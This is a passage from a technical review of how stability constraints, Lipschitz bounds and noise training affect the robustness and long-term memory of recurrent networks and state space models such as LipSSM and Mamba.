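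A comparison of defences should also hold clean accuracy constant, because a network can gain robustness by becoming less accurate overall. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two non-recurrent networks that both classify 45 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. One has a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other a bound of about 7,600. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the attacks grew stronger. It gave the correct class a lower probability on clean images, but that probability fell more slowly under attack. On digits, the Lipschitz and Noisy RNNs have nearly the same clean accuracy, at 99.2 and 99.1 per cent, but the antisymmetric and exponential networks do not match them.

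Recurrent networks with a prescribed gain would also be a useful baseline. Barbara and colleagues have made them fast enough to process images as 784-step sequences, but their image tests measured only speed and clean accuracy.

### Evidence from other groups

No independent group appears to have repeated the robustness experiments for either the Lipschitz RNN or the Noisy RNN, and no comparison of defences from 2025 or 2026 appears to test either network on perturbed inputs. Several other studies test related ideas or other recurrent networks.

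Wang and colleagues used the Lipschitz RNN as a baseline for modelling a simulated chemical reactor. They added Gaussian noise to the training targets and left the test inputs unperturbed, so the experiment measures resistance to overfitting. As the noise increased, the estimated Lipschitz constants of a standard network and an LSTM grew, while that of the Lipschitz RNN stayed below 1. The Lipschitz RNN was less accurate than Wang and colleagues' own constrained network and needed 5.6 times as many arithmetic operations. They estimated the Lipschitz constants from random pairs of inputs, a method that gave Hamelbeck and Schiffer much lower values than a directed search.

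*Robust Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks in Presence of Exogenous Noise* (2021) gives the closest independent support for the noise penalty. It adds an explicit penalty on the output variance that input noise would cause, estimated by linearizing the network. On MNIST images read row by row, with Gaussian noise added to the test inputs, this penalty reduced misclassifications at least threefold compared with ordinary training. Penalizing an upper bound on the variance instead improved robustness by about 50 per cent. The test used a basic recurrent network that ran for only 28 steps per image, and the study did not inject noise into the hidden state. Still, the results support the idea that penalizing the average effect of noise during training makes a recurrent network more accurate on noisy inputs.

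*Training Recurrent Neural Networks against Noisy Computations during Inference* (2018) injects noise into the internal computations of an LSTM that reads MNIST images row by row. With training noise of standard deviation 1.0, accuracy stayed above 98 per cent at every level of computational noise tested. The noise entered at the same place in training and testing, which makes the task easier than training with hidden-state noise and testing on changed pixels.

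*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the membrane potential of spiking neurons, which is similar to adding noise to the hidden state of a recurrent network. A spiking neuron accumulates input in its membrane potential and fires when the potential crosses a threshold, so a tiny change near the threshold can switch its output on or off. With noise, the probability of firing changes gradually instead. The method also trains the network to keep most neurons' potentials away from the threshold, and the two measures together improved robustness to attacks on CIFAR-10. This benefit depends partly on the threshold, which a tanh unit does not have.

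*Sensitivity Analysis of GRU, LSTM and Transformer Encoder in Classification* (2026) tests classifiers for automated driving systems with several kinds of signal corruption, each at five levels. Timing errors, which both 2021 studies left out, did the most damage. Even at the mildest level, the macro-F1 score (an average over classes that combines missed cases and false alarms) was about 0.50 for the GRU and the LSTM and 0.53 for the Transformer. At the most severe level, it was 0.44 for the GRU, 0.43 for the LSTM and 0.46 for the Transformer. Under another kind of corruption, the GRU's score fell only from 0.856 to 0.805 and the LSTM's from 0.855 to 0.810.

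A Lipschitz bound gives little protection against timing errors, because a short delay can be a large change in Euclidean distance. For example, delaying a single one-step pulse of height 1 by one step changes the input by √2, while deleting the pulse changes it by only 1.

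## What stability costs in long-term memory

In a contracting network, a change in one input, k steps before the last, can move the final hidden state by at most ρ^k · L_x times the size of that change. This bound shrinks as k grows and applies equally to errors and useful information, so the effects of both fade over time.

Increasing the output weights to recover early inputs also makes the network more sensitive to errors in recent ones. In the scalar linear network with a = 0.99, a difference in the first of 784 pixels shrinks to 0.00038 of its size by the end. An output weight of about 2,600 would restore it, but would also multiply an error in the last pixel by 2,600. An error of 0.001 there would then change the output more than twice as much as a difference of 1 in the first pixel.

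### How much history a contracting network can use

Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, calculated how many past inputs can still matter. Their Lemma 1 compares a contracting network with a copy that starts from a hidden state of zero k steps before the end, and so receives only the last k inputs. Suppose that no input is larger than B and that a zero input leaves a zero state unchanged. The hidden state then never exceeds L_x·B/(1−ρ), so the two states differ by at most that much when the copy starts. Each input they share shrinks the difference by at least a factor of ρ. The difference is therefore at most ε once

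k ≥ log(L_x·B / ((1−ρ)·ε)) / log(1/ρ)

For L_x = 1, inputs of size 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, this gives:

| Contraction factor ρ | History that Lemma 1 requires | Steps until one input's effect is below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 917 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 11,508 | 4,603 |

The histories in the second column are longer than those in the third because the lemma covers the case where all the older inputs act in the same direction. The lemma gives an upper limit on useful history, and a network may forget much sooner. At ρ = 0.99, the limit exceeds the length of a whole MNIST image, although the first pixel keeps less than a thousandth of its influence by the end. To keep half of the first pixel's influence, ρ must be at least 0.9991. Under the general bound for contracting networks, an error of at most ε at every step can then move the final state by up to 1,130·L_x·ε, compared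 with 100·L_x·ε at ρ = 0.99.

Miller and Hardt also proved that gradient descent gives the full network and the truncated copy nearly the same final weights if they start with the same weights, k is large enough, and the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/t at training step t. This guarantee is much weaker in practice. The required k grows with (1−ρ)⁻³ times the logarithm of the number of training steps. If the omitted constants are all 1, a network with ρ = 0.9 would need a window of more than 65,000 inputs after 1,000 training steps. In simulations, the bound also failed for constant learning rates, which are common.

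### Four tasks with and without a stability constraint

To measure what recurrent networks lose when they are made stable, Miller and Hardt trained standard tanh networks and LSTMs on four tasks, with and without a stability constraint. The tasks were predicting the next notes in Bach chorales (JSB Chorales), labelling words in airline queries (ATIS), predicting the next word in WikiText-2, and predicting the next character in the Penn Treebank.

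For the tanh network, the constraint was ‖W‖ < 1. The singular values of W are the factors by which it stretches different directions. After every training step, any that had reached 1 were reduced to just below 1.

The LSTM needed several limits. After each training step, the rows of its weight matrices were rescaled so that the absolute values in each row summed to at most a fixed amount. Each input entry was kept between −0.75 and 0.75, and the forget gate's bias between −0.25 and 0.25. Together, these limits keep the forget gate below 0.64 and make the LSTM contracting when the distance between two states is measured as the largest difference in any entry.

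| Task and measure | Tanh network, free | Tanh network, stable | LSTM, free | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chorales, negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Airline queries, F1 score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| WikiText-2 words, perplexity (lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Penn Treebank characters, bits per character (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

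Stability barely reduced the tanh network's performance, and slightly improved its word prediction. It reduced the LSTM's performance a little on music and airline queries but much more on text. The LSTM's perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by 18 per cent, though it still did better than either tanh network. In character prediction, its loss rose by half a bit per character, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next character fell from 0.38 to 0.27, and it did no better than the stable tanh network.

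The LSTM's constraint was stricter than the tanh network's, so the table does not show that stability is inherently harder for an LSTM. A tanh network with ‖W‖ = 0.999 satisfies its constraint and can still retain information for thousands of steps. But an LSTM cell that keeps at most 64 per cent of its contents per step has at most 1.2 per cent left after ten steps. The other route for information, through the hidden state and back into the cell, also has small weights. Miller and Hardt call their LSTM conditions restrictive and suggest that weaker ones could reduce the loss.

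The tuning may also have made the stable networks look worse than they are. The learning rate, dropout and other settings were chosen to suit the unconstrained networks and were not tuned again for the stable ones. The unconstrained word-level LSTM, for instance, worked best with a dropout rate of 0.65, which may be too high for a network with less effective memory.

None of these tasks tests memory over hundreds of steps. In training, gradients went back at most 35 steps in the word models and 150 in the character models. The results show that much ordinary sequence prediction works without long memory, but they don't show that stable networks have long memory.

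### Were the free networks stable anyway?

Miller and Hardt argue that the performance an LSTM loses on text when constrained to be stable is partly illusory, because the unconstrained LSTMs were already stable on the data. Contraction requires the network to bring every pair of hidden states closer together for every input. They tested a weaker property, using only inputs from the data and searching by gradient ascent for the pair of hidden states that the network drives apart most. After about 80 steps for the character model and 100 for the word model, even the worst pair they found was closer together than at the start.

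They offer two further pieces of evidence. In the free language models, the gradient of the loss with respect to an input became very small as the input lay further in the past, though it shrank more slowly in the LSTM than in the tanh network. On both words and music, lengthening a free network's window of past inputs soon stopped improving its predictions.

This evidence supports their claim that the free networks made little use of distant inputs, but the loss in accuracy is still real. A network that shrinks a difference by a tenth over 80 steps multiplies it by an average of 0.9987 per step. In the constrained LSTM, the direct memory in a cell falls over 80 steps to less than 10⁻¹⁵ of its original size. Both networks would count as stable in the weaker sense, but the first can remember for far longer. The loss of accuracy in the table is therefore better explained by fast forgetting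 than by stability as such.

The weaker property also gives limited protection against perturbations. A network that shrinks differences between states over 80 steps may still enlarge them greatly over the first 20. The search can miss the worst pair of states, and an attacker can choose inputs that never occur in the data.

The music experiment is a counterexample to the broader claim that trained networks end up stable. When Miller and Hardt trained free networks on short stretches of music, the estimated one-step expansion factor was about 3.5, and the networks predicted held-out music better than stable networks did. With longer stretches, the factor fell to about 1.5, still well above the stability threshold of 1, and the advantage disappeared.

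### When memory has to fade slowly

Some targets depend on more than a fixed window of recent inputs because the importance of past inputs fades slowly. Suppose the correct prediction is a weighted sum in which the jth most recent input has weight c/j^α. With c = 1 and α = 1.1, the thousandth input still has a weight of 0.0005, whereas in a scalar linear network with a = 0.9 its weight is less than 10⁻⁴⁵.

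Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, calculated the smallest error a contracting network can achieve on such a target when the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers. The network may be nonlinear, but its state Jacobian must have a norm of at most ρ at every reachable state. The derivative of its update with respect to the input must be at most K, and the derivative of its output with respect to the state must be at most M.

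The proof examines the average product of the prediction and the input at lag j, which is the weight that the network effectively gives to that input. For Gaussian inputs, this average equals the average derivative of the prediction with respect to the input. That derivative contains a product of j−1 state Jacobians, so the weight is at most M·K·ρ^(j−1) for every lag from 2 onward. Beyond some lag this exponential limit drops below the target's weight, and the network misses at least the difference. With δ = −log ρ, which is close to 1−ρ, adding up the squares of what it misses gives, for small δ,

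error ≥ C·[δ / log(e/δ)]^(2α−1)

The constant C depends on α, c, K and M. For the error to approach zero, ρ must approach 1. For α = 1.1, ignoring the logarithm, an error ten times smaller requires 1−ρ to be about 6.8 times smaller. This makes the general bound on how far constant input errors can move the hidden state, L_x·ε/(1−ρ), about 6.8 times larger.

Long memory places a much smaller demand on the number of hidden units. Song proved that the best linear recurrence with r units approximates the same target with an error that falls like e^(−√r), up to constants in the exponent. Doubling the number of correct digits therefore takes about four times as many units. But this result allows the units to decay as slowly as necessary, and adding units cannot compensate for a limit on how slowly they decay.

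The experiments test this distinction with 64-step input windows and α = 1.1. One model was a linear recurrence in which each unit decays at its own trained rate, never slower than a factor of ρ per step. With 128 units and ρ fixed at 0.8, it left 1.1 per cent of the target's variance unexplained. Its weights were limited to ‖B‖ ≤ 2 for the input and ‖C‖ ≤ 2 for the output, so M·K is at most 4. By the theorem's inequality, at least about 0.6 per cent of the variance must then remain unexplained, so the trained model was within a factor of two of the bound.

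Song also tested exponentially fading targets to check that the curve's shape was not the problem. The same linear model left only 0.0007 per cent of the target unexplained when the target faded by a factor of 0.8 per step, matching ρ. It left 4.5 per cent unexplained when the factor was 0.9, and adding units made almost no difference. An attention-based model, which has no contracting state, left 0.056 per cent of the power-law target unexplained.

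Raising ρ helped far more than adding units. With 16 units, the linear model's unexplained share of the power-law target fell from 6.2 per cent at ρ = 0.5 to 0.00075 per cent at ρ = 0.995. For a second recurrence, whose decay rates depended on the input, the unexplained share fell from 6.8 per cent to about 0.2 per cent by ρ = 0.95 and then stopped improving. A ρ close to 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a close fit. The test at ρ = 0.995 was also easy, because the state fades over about 200 steps and the window contained only 64. Both recurrences were linear in the previous state, so the experiments do not cover tanh networks.

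Earlier work had established the same general obstacle and called it the "curse of memory". As Song describes it, Li and colleagues (2021) analysed the worst-case error and training difficulties of linear recurrent networks on slowly fading targets. Wang, Li and Li (2024), in *Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, obtained worst-case results for nonlinear networks, and Wang and Xue (2023) proved that memory decays exponentially in stacked state space models. The 2026 bound applies to average forecast error instead and contains ρ explicitly, so it gives the margin needed for a chosen accuracy.

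Distant observations may improve a forecast only slightly, even when their influence fades slowly. Song calculated the effect of dropping them for fractional noise, a standard model of long memory in which the weights of past observations fall as 1/j^(1+d). Using only the latest L observations raises the variance of the forecast error by a fraction of about d²/L, which is 0.16 per cent for d = 0.4 and L = 100. A contracting network could therefore forecast this process well even though its memory is, in the technical sense, too short.

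### A stored bit that survives errors

All these limits assume contraction. Without it, a network can have a memory that is both permanent and robust, as a single unit shows:

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + x(t))

With zero input, this unit has stable resting points near 0.957 and −0.957, and can store one bit as the sign of its state. The slope of the update at each resting point is 0.17, so a small error shrinks by about five sixths in one step.

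Errors of up to 0.5 at every step cannot change the stored bit, however long the sequence is. If h is at least 0.71 and every input is at least −0.5, the next state is at least tanh(1.42 − 0.5), or 0.73, so the state can never fall below 0.71. By symmetry, the same holds for a negative bit. In the linear network with a = 1, the same errors could move the state by 392 over an MNIST image.

The network can still store new information. Even with an error of 0.5, an input of −3.5 takes any state to −0.76 or below in one step, and an input of 3.5 takes any state to 0.76 or above. As long as the signal consists of pulses of this size and all errors stay below 0.5, the unit holds the latest bit.

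Such a unit violates any contraction constraint, because under zero input its two resting points stay 1.91 apart forever. The slope of the update at h = 0 is 2, so if the state starts at zero, a first input of 0.000001 leads to the positive resting point within a few dozen steps, and one of −0.000001 leads to the negative one. The input-output gain is therefore enormous, and a certified radius computed from it would be almost zero. The argument in the last two paragraphs still proves robustness, but only for inputs that keep the state out of the sensitive region around zero, whereas a Lipschitz constant has to cover all inputs.

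The unit stores one bit, not the size of the pulse that set it. A network that must add up weak evidence from hundreds of pixels needs graded memory for at least part of that time, and graded memory still conflicts with robustness.

Robust storage also makes learning difficult, as Bengio, Simard and Frasconi argued in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent Is Difficult* (1994). It requires state Jacobians that shrink small errors, and these also shrink the gradient as it passes back through them. At the resting points of this unit, the gradient is multiplied by 0.17 at each step, leaving about 10⁻⁸ of it after ten steps. After 783 steps, a computer rounds it to zero, so although the unit still holds the bit, the gradient provides no information about how an early input could have stored a more useful one.

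Miller and Hardt infer from vanishing gradients that the unconstrained language models had little long-term memory. The gradient also vanishes in a network that stores a bit forever, which weakens this evidence. Their truncation test is more convincing because a copy of the network whose state starts from zero after the input pulse that set the bit would lose the bit. A network that relied on such bits would therefore do worse with a short window.

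### Clean accuracy on long sequences

Classifying digits one pixel at a time is a harder test of memory than the four tasks of Miller and Hardt, especially when the pixels are shuffled, which scatters the informative ones over all 784 steps. Over ten runs, the Lipschitz RNN of Erichson and colleagues reached a best accuracy of 99.4 per cent on ordered digits and 96.3 per cent on shuffled ones, with averages of 99.2 and 95.9 per cent.

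The best β was 0.65 or 0.70 for ordered digits and 0.80 or 0.85 for shuffled ones, although the settings listed for the main results use 0.75 for both. A higher β produces more rotation and less growth and decay. This may help on the shuffled task because the network has to retain more of the early inputs. In both tasks, a purely antisymmetric matrix (β = 1) did worse than the best intermediate value.

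The values of the damping parameter γ also suggest that different tasks need different amounts of forgetting. γ multiplied by the step size gives the share of a difference that the unit removes at each step, before the trained matrices add to this decay or offset it. In the published settings, this share is 0.003 per cent for digits, 5 per cent for characters in the Penn Treebank, and 72 per cent for speech frames. With 5 per cent damping, the Lipschitz RNN reached 1.43 bits per character on the Penn Treebank, close to the 1.4 of Miller and Hardt's unconstrained LSTM and well below the 1.9 of their stable one. The comparison is rough because the networks and training methods differed, but it suggests that moderate damping need not add half a bit per character.

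The digit results say less about the cost of stability, since the Lipschitz RNN imposes almost no decay there and does not guarantee contraction. Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021), in *RNNs of RNNs*, tested a design that does guarantee it in continuous time. It connects many small contracting networks, each of the form

dh/dt = −h + Wφ(h) + input

through linear links that form an antisymmetric matrix, or its equivalent in a weighted distance. For two copies of the whole system, the links contribute nothing to the growth of the distance between them, for the same reason that hᵀKh = 0 in the antisymmetric RNN. The assembly therefore inherits the contraction of its parts, however strong the links are.

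The best version consisted of 16 networks of 32 ReLU units each. Kozachkov and colleagues gave these networks fixed random weights, 96.7 per cent of which were zero, and trained only the input and output layers and the links between the networks.

| Network | Ordered digits | Shuffled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential NAIS-Net, with enforced stability | 94.3% | 90.8% |
| Unitary RNN | 95.1% | 91.4% |
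| LSTM | 97.3% | 92.7% |
| Antisymmetric RNN | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Exponential RNN, 360 units | 98.4% | 96.2% |
| Lipschitz RNN | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| Linked contracting networks | 99.0% | 96.9% |

The two stability-oriented designs rank at the top in these results, and the unitary network, which was built to preserve everything, ranks near the bottom. On CIFAR-10 images read pixel by pixel, the linked networks reached 65.7 per cent accuracy and the Lipschitz RNN reached 64.2. The state space model S4 reached 91.1 per cent with about 60 times as many trained parameters, so neither design is close to the best a recurrent model can do on this task.

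A contracting network's ability to remember 784 shuffled pixels needs explaining. When the ReLU units are inactive, the term −h shrinks every difference between two states by a factor of e per unit of time, regardless of the links. At that rate, the time step would have to be below 0.003 for a tenth of the first pixel's influence to last until the end of the sequence.

A larger step may work because the Euler method weakens the contraction. Each step multiplies the amplitude of a rotation with frequency ω and damping rate 1 by √((1−η)² + η²ω²). For η = 0.03, this factor exceeds 1 when ω is above 8.1. Training can strengthen the links without limit, so the discrete network that classifies the digits may preserve or enlarge some differences while its continuous counterpart contracts. The high accuracy therefore does not prove that a contracting recurrence can hold information for 784 steps.

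Kozachkov and colleagues also removed the constraint on the links. With 24 fixed subnetworks, accuracy on shuffled digits fell from 96.7 to 47.0 per cent. When they trained the subnetworks as well, accuracy barely changed, from 94.9 to 94.56 per cent, probably because training could then correct instabilities that the links introduced. The constraint did not reduce accuracy in either case, but each control was a single run, and the drop to 47.0 per cent looks more like failed training than a loss of memory.

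Noise-padded CIFAR-10 tests memory directly. The network reads an image one row at a time over 32 steps, then receives 968 steps of Gaussian noise before classifying it. Erichson and colleagues reached 59.0 per cent accuracy with the Lipschitz RNN, against 48.3 for the antisymmetric RNN and 11.6 for an LSTM, barely above chance. A linear network with a = 0.99 would keep only 0.006 per cent of the last row's signal, obscured by accumulated noise. The Lipschitz RNN evidently learned to retain information despite later disturbances, so a trained network can combine long memory with tolerance of random noise. However, the training data included this noise, and it always came after the image.

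### Does noise in training shorten memory?

The penalty that hidden-state noise adds to the loss contains long products of state Jacobians, so Lim and colleagues expect it to favour slower, more stable dynamics. In principle, smaller products also mean a shorter memory. But their noisy networks were almost as accurate as the Lipschitz RNN on clean ordered digits, so any loss of memory had little effect on accuracy in this task.

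The single-unit examples suggest why. In the linear network with a = 1, noise from all 784 steps accumulates in the state, whereas each step of the two-state unit removes most of the earlier noise, so the accumulated variance is about 760 times smaller. Multiplicative noise of the kind Lim and colleagues used is proportional to the rate of change, so it vanishes at a resting point. Training with noise should therefore favour storing information in discrete states rather than as a graded value, without necessarily shortening memory.

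Stronger noise would change this. Additive noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 at every step flips the two-state unit's bit at least once in more than 40 per cent of 784-step sequences. With a standard deviation of 0.005, the additive noise per step in the digit experiments, a flip almost never happens. Somewhere between these levels, noise must begin to destroy the memories that weaker noise favours. Finding that point in a trained network would require varying both the noise and the number of steps between the informative input and the answer, but the digit task keeps the sequence length fixed.

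## Do the results carry over to state space models?

A state space model is a recurrent network with no nonlinearity in its state update. Each layer computes

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B x(t),  y(t) = C h(t) + D x(t)

and nonlinear functions act only between layers. In S4, an early model of this kind, A and B stay the same for every input once training ends. In Mamba, the update also depends on the current input. The theory of input perturbations becomes simpler for S4, but it needs an extra term for Mamba.

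### A fixed linear update

The state Jacobian is A at every step, so k steps multiply a change in the state by A^k. Because the matrix never changes, its eigenvalues do determine the long-run behaviour, unlike those of the alternating matrices of Manchester and colleagues. If they all lie inside the unit circle (that is, have magnitudes below 1), then ‖A^k‖ ≤ Kρ^k for some constant K and some ρ below 1. Adding up the effects of all inputs gives

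input-output gain ≤ ‖D‖ + K·‖C‖·‖B‖ / (1−ρ)

for sequences of any length. Many models use a diagonal A. Each entry of the state then behaves like the scalar linear network, and K is 1. The bound still grows as ρ approaches 1, which long memory requires.

State space models can keep their eigenvalues inside the unit circle by construction. They start from a differential equation whose eigenvalues have negative real parts and convert it to discrete steps. The zero-order hold, which treats the input as constant during each step, turns an eigenvalue λ into e^(λη) for a step of size η, which has magnitude below 1 for every positive η. The Euler method used in the antisymmetric RNN does not guarantee this.

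A forecaster that feeds its predictions back as inputs has a second set of eigenvalues to control, those of the feedback loop. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) analyses Spacetime, which has an encoder that reads past data and a decoder that feeds its predictions back as inputs. With the nonlinear parts removed, the forecast is a matrix H times the input, so the worst perturbation of norm 1 changes the forecast by the largest singular value of H. An unstable encoder makes this value grow exponentially with the length of the input window, and an unstable feedback loop makes it grow with the forecast horizon. The loop can be unstable even if the decoder is stable. For example, a scalar decoder with weight 0.9 and feedback of 0.2 multiplies an error by 1.1 at every forecast step.

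In a test on a noisy sine wave, the attack error grew with both the window and the horizon. However, the published eigenvalues do not fit the explanation. In the models with different windows, the encoder's largest eigenvalue was between 0.87 and 0.93, which makes the encoder stable, so the error should level off as the window grows. The numbers make sense if the ranges for the two experiments were swapped.

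### Prescribing the gain of a whole stack

The product of the layers' gains can be much larger than the gain of the network. Suppose one layer amplifies its first channel tenfold and leaves the second unchanged, while the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a gain of 10, so the product is 100, but together they amplify each channel only tenfold.

*LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by passing a weighted distance from layer to layer. Each layer satisfies a matrix inequality like the one for robust recurrent networks, and its output is measured with the same weights as the next layer's input. In the two-channel example, counting the second channel ten times as much between the layers gives the correct bound of 10.

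Training does not need to check the inequality, because a formula produces only permitted matrices. It uses the Cayley transform

(I + K + Y)⁻¹ (I − K − Y)

where K is antisymmetric and Y has no negative eigenvalues. The result always has a norm of at most 1. For single numbers, K is zero and the formula becomes (1−Y)/(1+Y), which lies between −1 and 1 for every Y ≥ 0. LipSSM splits this matrix into four blocks and rescales them to obtain A, B, C and D.

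Yoshino and colleagues tested how tight the formula's bound is by setting it to 1 and searching over inputs and weights for the largest sensitivity. They found sensitivities of at least 0.996 in networks with up to eight layers. A trained network can still be far below its bound. On a task with a prescribed gain of 10, the measured sensitivity was 1.1, 1.9 or 6.0, depending on how much memory the task required.

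That task was to reproduce y = tanh(h), where h(t) = a·h(t−1) + x(t). LipSSM's normalized squared error was 0.0005 for a = 0.1 and 0.0031 for a = 0.9, compared with 0.13 and 0.43 for the best convolutional network with the same guarantee. Longer memory cannot fully explain this advantage. At a = 0.1, an input keeps only a hundredth of its influence after two steps, so even the shortest convolution covered nearly all the inputs that mattered. Its error was still 0.27, so the convolutional networks probably trained badly. They ran about ten times faster than LipSSM. The experiments included no attacks or noisy inputs.

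### When the input controls the memory

Mamba computes its step size, B and C from the current input. Because A is diagonal, each entry of the state has its own scalar update, which can be written as

h(t) = α(x(t))·h(t−1) + β(x(t))

Here α sets how much of the old state remains, and β is what the input adds. Consider a second run with perturbed inputs x̃(t) and states h̃(t), and let e(t) = h̃(t) − h(t). Subtracting the two updates, then adding and subtracting α(x̃(t))·h(t−1), gives

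e(t) = α(x̃(t))·e(t−1) + [α(x̃(t)) − α(x(t))]·h(t−1) + [β(x̃(t)) − β(x(t))]

The first term is the old error and the last is the new error that enters with the input, as in the general gain inequality. The middle term is proportional to the state and appears because the perturbation also changes how much of that state the layer keeps. If h is 50 and the perturbation raises α by 0.01, the state moves by 0.5 even if β does not change.

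Suppose that α always lies between 0 and a limit ρ below 1, that β never exceeds b in size, and that both runs start from zero. The state then never exceeds b/(1−ρ). If L_α and L_β are the Lipschitz constants of α and β, a perturbation of at most ε at every step moves the state by at most

ε · [L_β/(1−ρ) + L_α·b/(1−ρ)²]

The square reflects how sensitive the state is to α and is not an artefact of the proof. If β stays at 1, the state settles at 1/(1−α), so raising α from 0.99 to 0.991 moves the settled state from 100 to about 111.

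*How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* gives a bound of this form for a whole gated layer:

(‖W_O‖·‖W_V‖ / (1−ρ)) · (1 + R·r / (4(1−ρ)))

W_V maps the input into the state, and W_O maps the state to the output. R is the maximum length of the normalized input, r is the maximum length of any row in the gate's weight matrix, and 1/4 is the maximum slope of the logistic function. If the norms of W_V and W_O and the product R·r all equal 1, and the gate is capped at ρ = 0.99, the bound is 2,600. It would be 100 if the gate did not depend on the input. Each gate uses a single row of the gate matrix, so only the row lengths need a limit, not the matrix's norm. The gate must also be capped below 1, because the bound goes to infinity as ρ approaches 1.

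Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, also require a minimum rate of decay. They prove that if the state decays at least that fast for every input, bounded inputs keep it bounded. This limits the size of h(t−1) in the middle term, but it is not a Lipschitz bound because it does not limit the difference between two runs whose inputs lead to different updates.

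### A bound without a cap on the gate

Mamba has no cap on α, but it links α and β in a way that makes one unnecessary. With the zero-order hold, the update is

h(t) = α(t)·h(t−1) + (1 − α(t))·c(t), with α(t) = e^(−λτ(t))

The decay rate λ is fixed. The timescale τ(t) is the step size that the layer computes from the input, and c(t) is the value the state would settle at if the input stayed constant. When α is close to 1, the layer keeps nearly all of the old state but takes in almost nothing new.

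*A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (Humphries and Midgley, 2026) uses this link to bound the error at every sequence length. The bound assumes that c never exceeds M in size, that the perturbation changes c by at most ε, and that it changes the logarithm of τ by at most θ. The weight of the new input, 1−α, changes proportionally less than τ does, so a 10 per cent longer timescale raises this weight by at most 10 per cent. In general, α changes by at most (e^θ − 1)(1−α).

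In this form of the update, the middle term is the change in α times the distance between the old state and c, which is at most 2M. The error therefore satisfies

|e(t)| ≤ α·|e(t−1)| + (1−α)·[ε + 2M(e^θ − 1)]

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the old error and the bracket. If the two runs start from the same state, the error never exceeds the bracket, however long the sequence is. For M = 1 and θ = 0.01, the bracket is ε + 0.0201. Humphries and Midgley construct runs whose error comes arbitrarily close to ε + 0.01, so for small perturbations the part of the bracket due to the timescale is at most about twice as large as necessary.

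This bound allows much longer memory than a contraction factor does. Let λ = 1, and suppose a cell receives τ = 5 at the first step and τ = 0.00001 at each of the next 783. The cell copies the first value of c almost exactly and loses less than 1 per cent of it over the remaining steps. The scalar linear network with a = 1 also keeps its first input, but an error of ε at every step can move its final state by 784ε.

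In Mamba, τ is the softplus function, log(1 + e^z), of a number z computed from the input. z has to change by about 16.5 to switch between the two timescales. If an input signal with a range of 1 controls the switch, an error of ε changes log τ by at most 16.5ε. With M = 1 and c changing by at most ε, the final state then moves by at most about 34ε for small ε. The cell is this robust because it copies one chosen input instead of adding up hundreds. A perturbation large enough to switch τ back to 5 would overwrite the memory, and crafted text can degrade what Mamba-based language models retain.

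An earlier 2026 bound by Cao and colleagues, as Humphries and Midgley describe it, measures the change in τ by subtraction instead of on a log scale. The errors don't shrink as 1−α does, so the bound grows in proportion to sequence length unless τ has a lower limit. Humphries and Midgley compared the two methods on two small models trained on one day of stock-market order data. In one model, τ stayed between 0.001 and 0.1. For each of its blocks, the subtraction bound was tighter for only about the first eight steps, and by 5,000 steps it was about 540 times as large as the log-scale bound. In the other, which used Mamba's softplus and had a proven lower limit on τ as small as 10⁻²¹, it was about 20,000 times as large.

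Even the better bound is too loose to certify predictions. For one block, it allows the output to change by 9.3 million times the change in the normalized input. Across the blocks, the bounds were between 300,000 and 3.2 million times the sensitivity that gradient attacks found. Most of this gap arises because the bound must hold for every possible input. A separate bound for small perturbations around a particular input was at most 12.7 times the attack result. The attacks also give some direct evidence of how sensitivity changes with sequence length. The largest sensitivity they found rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 7.3 as sequences grew from 10 to 5,000 steps.

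Rounding can break the theorem's assumptions. In the low-precision bfloat16 format, α rounds to exactly 1 in the slowest cells of the model with limited timescales, so their update is no longer a weighted average. The released Mamba code also uses a slightly different input term, for which the proof needs larger constants and an upper limit on τ. The theorem does not cover Mamba-3, whose state is complex-valued.

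LipSSM is the only one of these designs that fixes the gain of a whole network before training, but its recurrence cannot depend on the input. The bound for gated layers allows that dependence and shows which weights to restrict, but it caps the layer's memory. The log-timescale bound has no such cap, but it has to be calculated after training and covers only one block at a time. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) sketches how to derive a local Lipschitz bound for an entire Mamba network, component by component, and leaves a rigorous stability analysis to future work.

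### A more stable core with the same forecasts

Zubić and Scaramuzza tested whether making Mamba's recurrence more stable also makes its forecasts more robust. They used SST, a forecaster that combines a Mamba branch for long-range patterns with an attention branch for recent data. During training, they penalized violations of passivity, a control-theory condition that limits the rise in the state's stored energy at each step to the product of the input and the output. The tests covered seven datasets and four forecast horizons.

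On clean data, the penalty cut the average violation by 92 per cent and left the forecast error almost unchanged. The test inputs were then corrupted with Gaussian noise, spikes, missing blocks, amplitude shifts or a repeated last value. Averaged over these five perturbations, the violation fell by 78 per cent, from 0.02345 to 0.00512, although the paper's text gives the reduction as about 60 per cent. The state also became slightly smaller. The squared forecast error was 0.70808 without the penalty and 0.70809 with it.

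Their main explanation is that the penalty acts only on the Mamba recurrence. The normalization, the direct connections around the branch, the router that weights the two branches and the output layers absorb much of the perturbation's effect on the forecast. In the penalized models, the router gave the Mamba branch only about 31 per cent of the weight. They also note that the corruption appeared only at test time, so the models could not adapt to it during training.

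Passivity is also the wrong property for limiting sensitivity because, like contraction alone, it does not limit the gain. A layer that multiplies its input by 1,000 is passive, since the product of its input and output is never negative. Penalizing the gain of the whole forecaster would test the idea more directly.

### Adversarial training on forecasts and images

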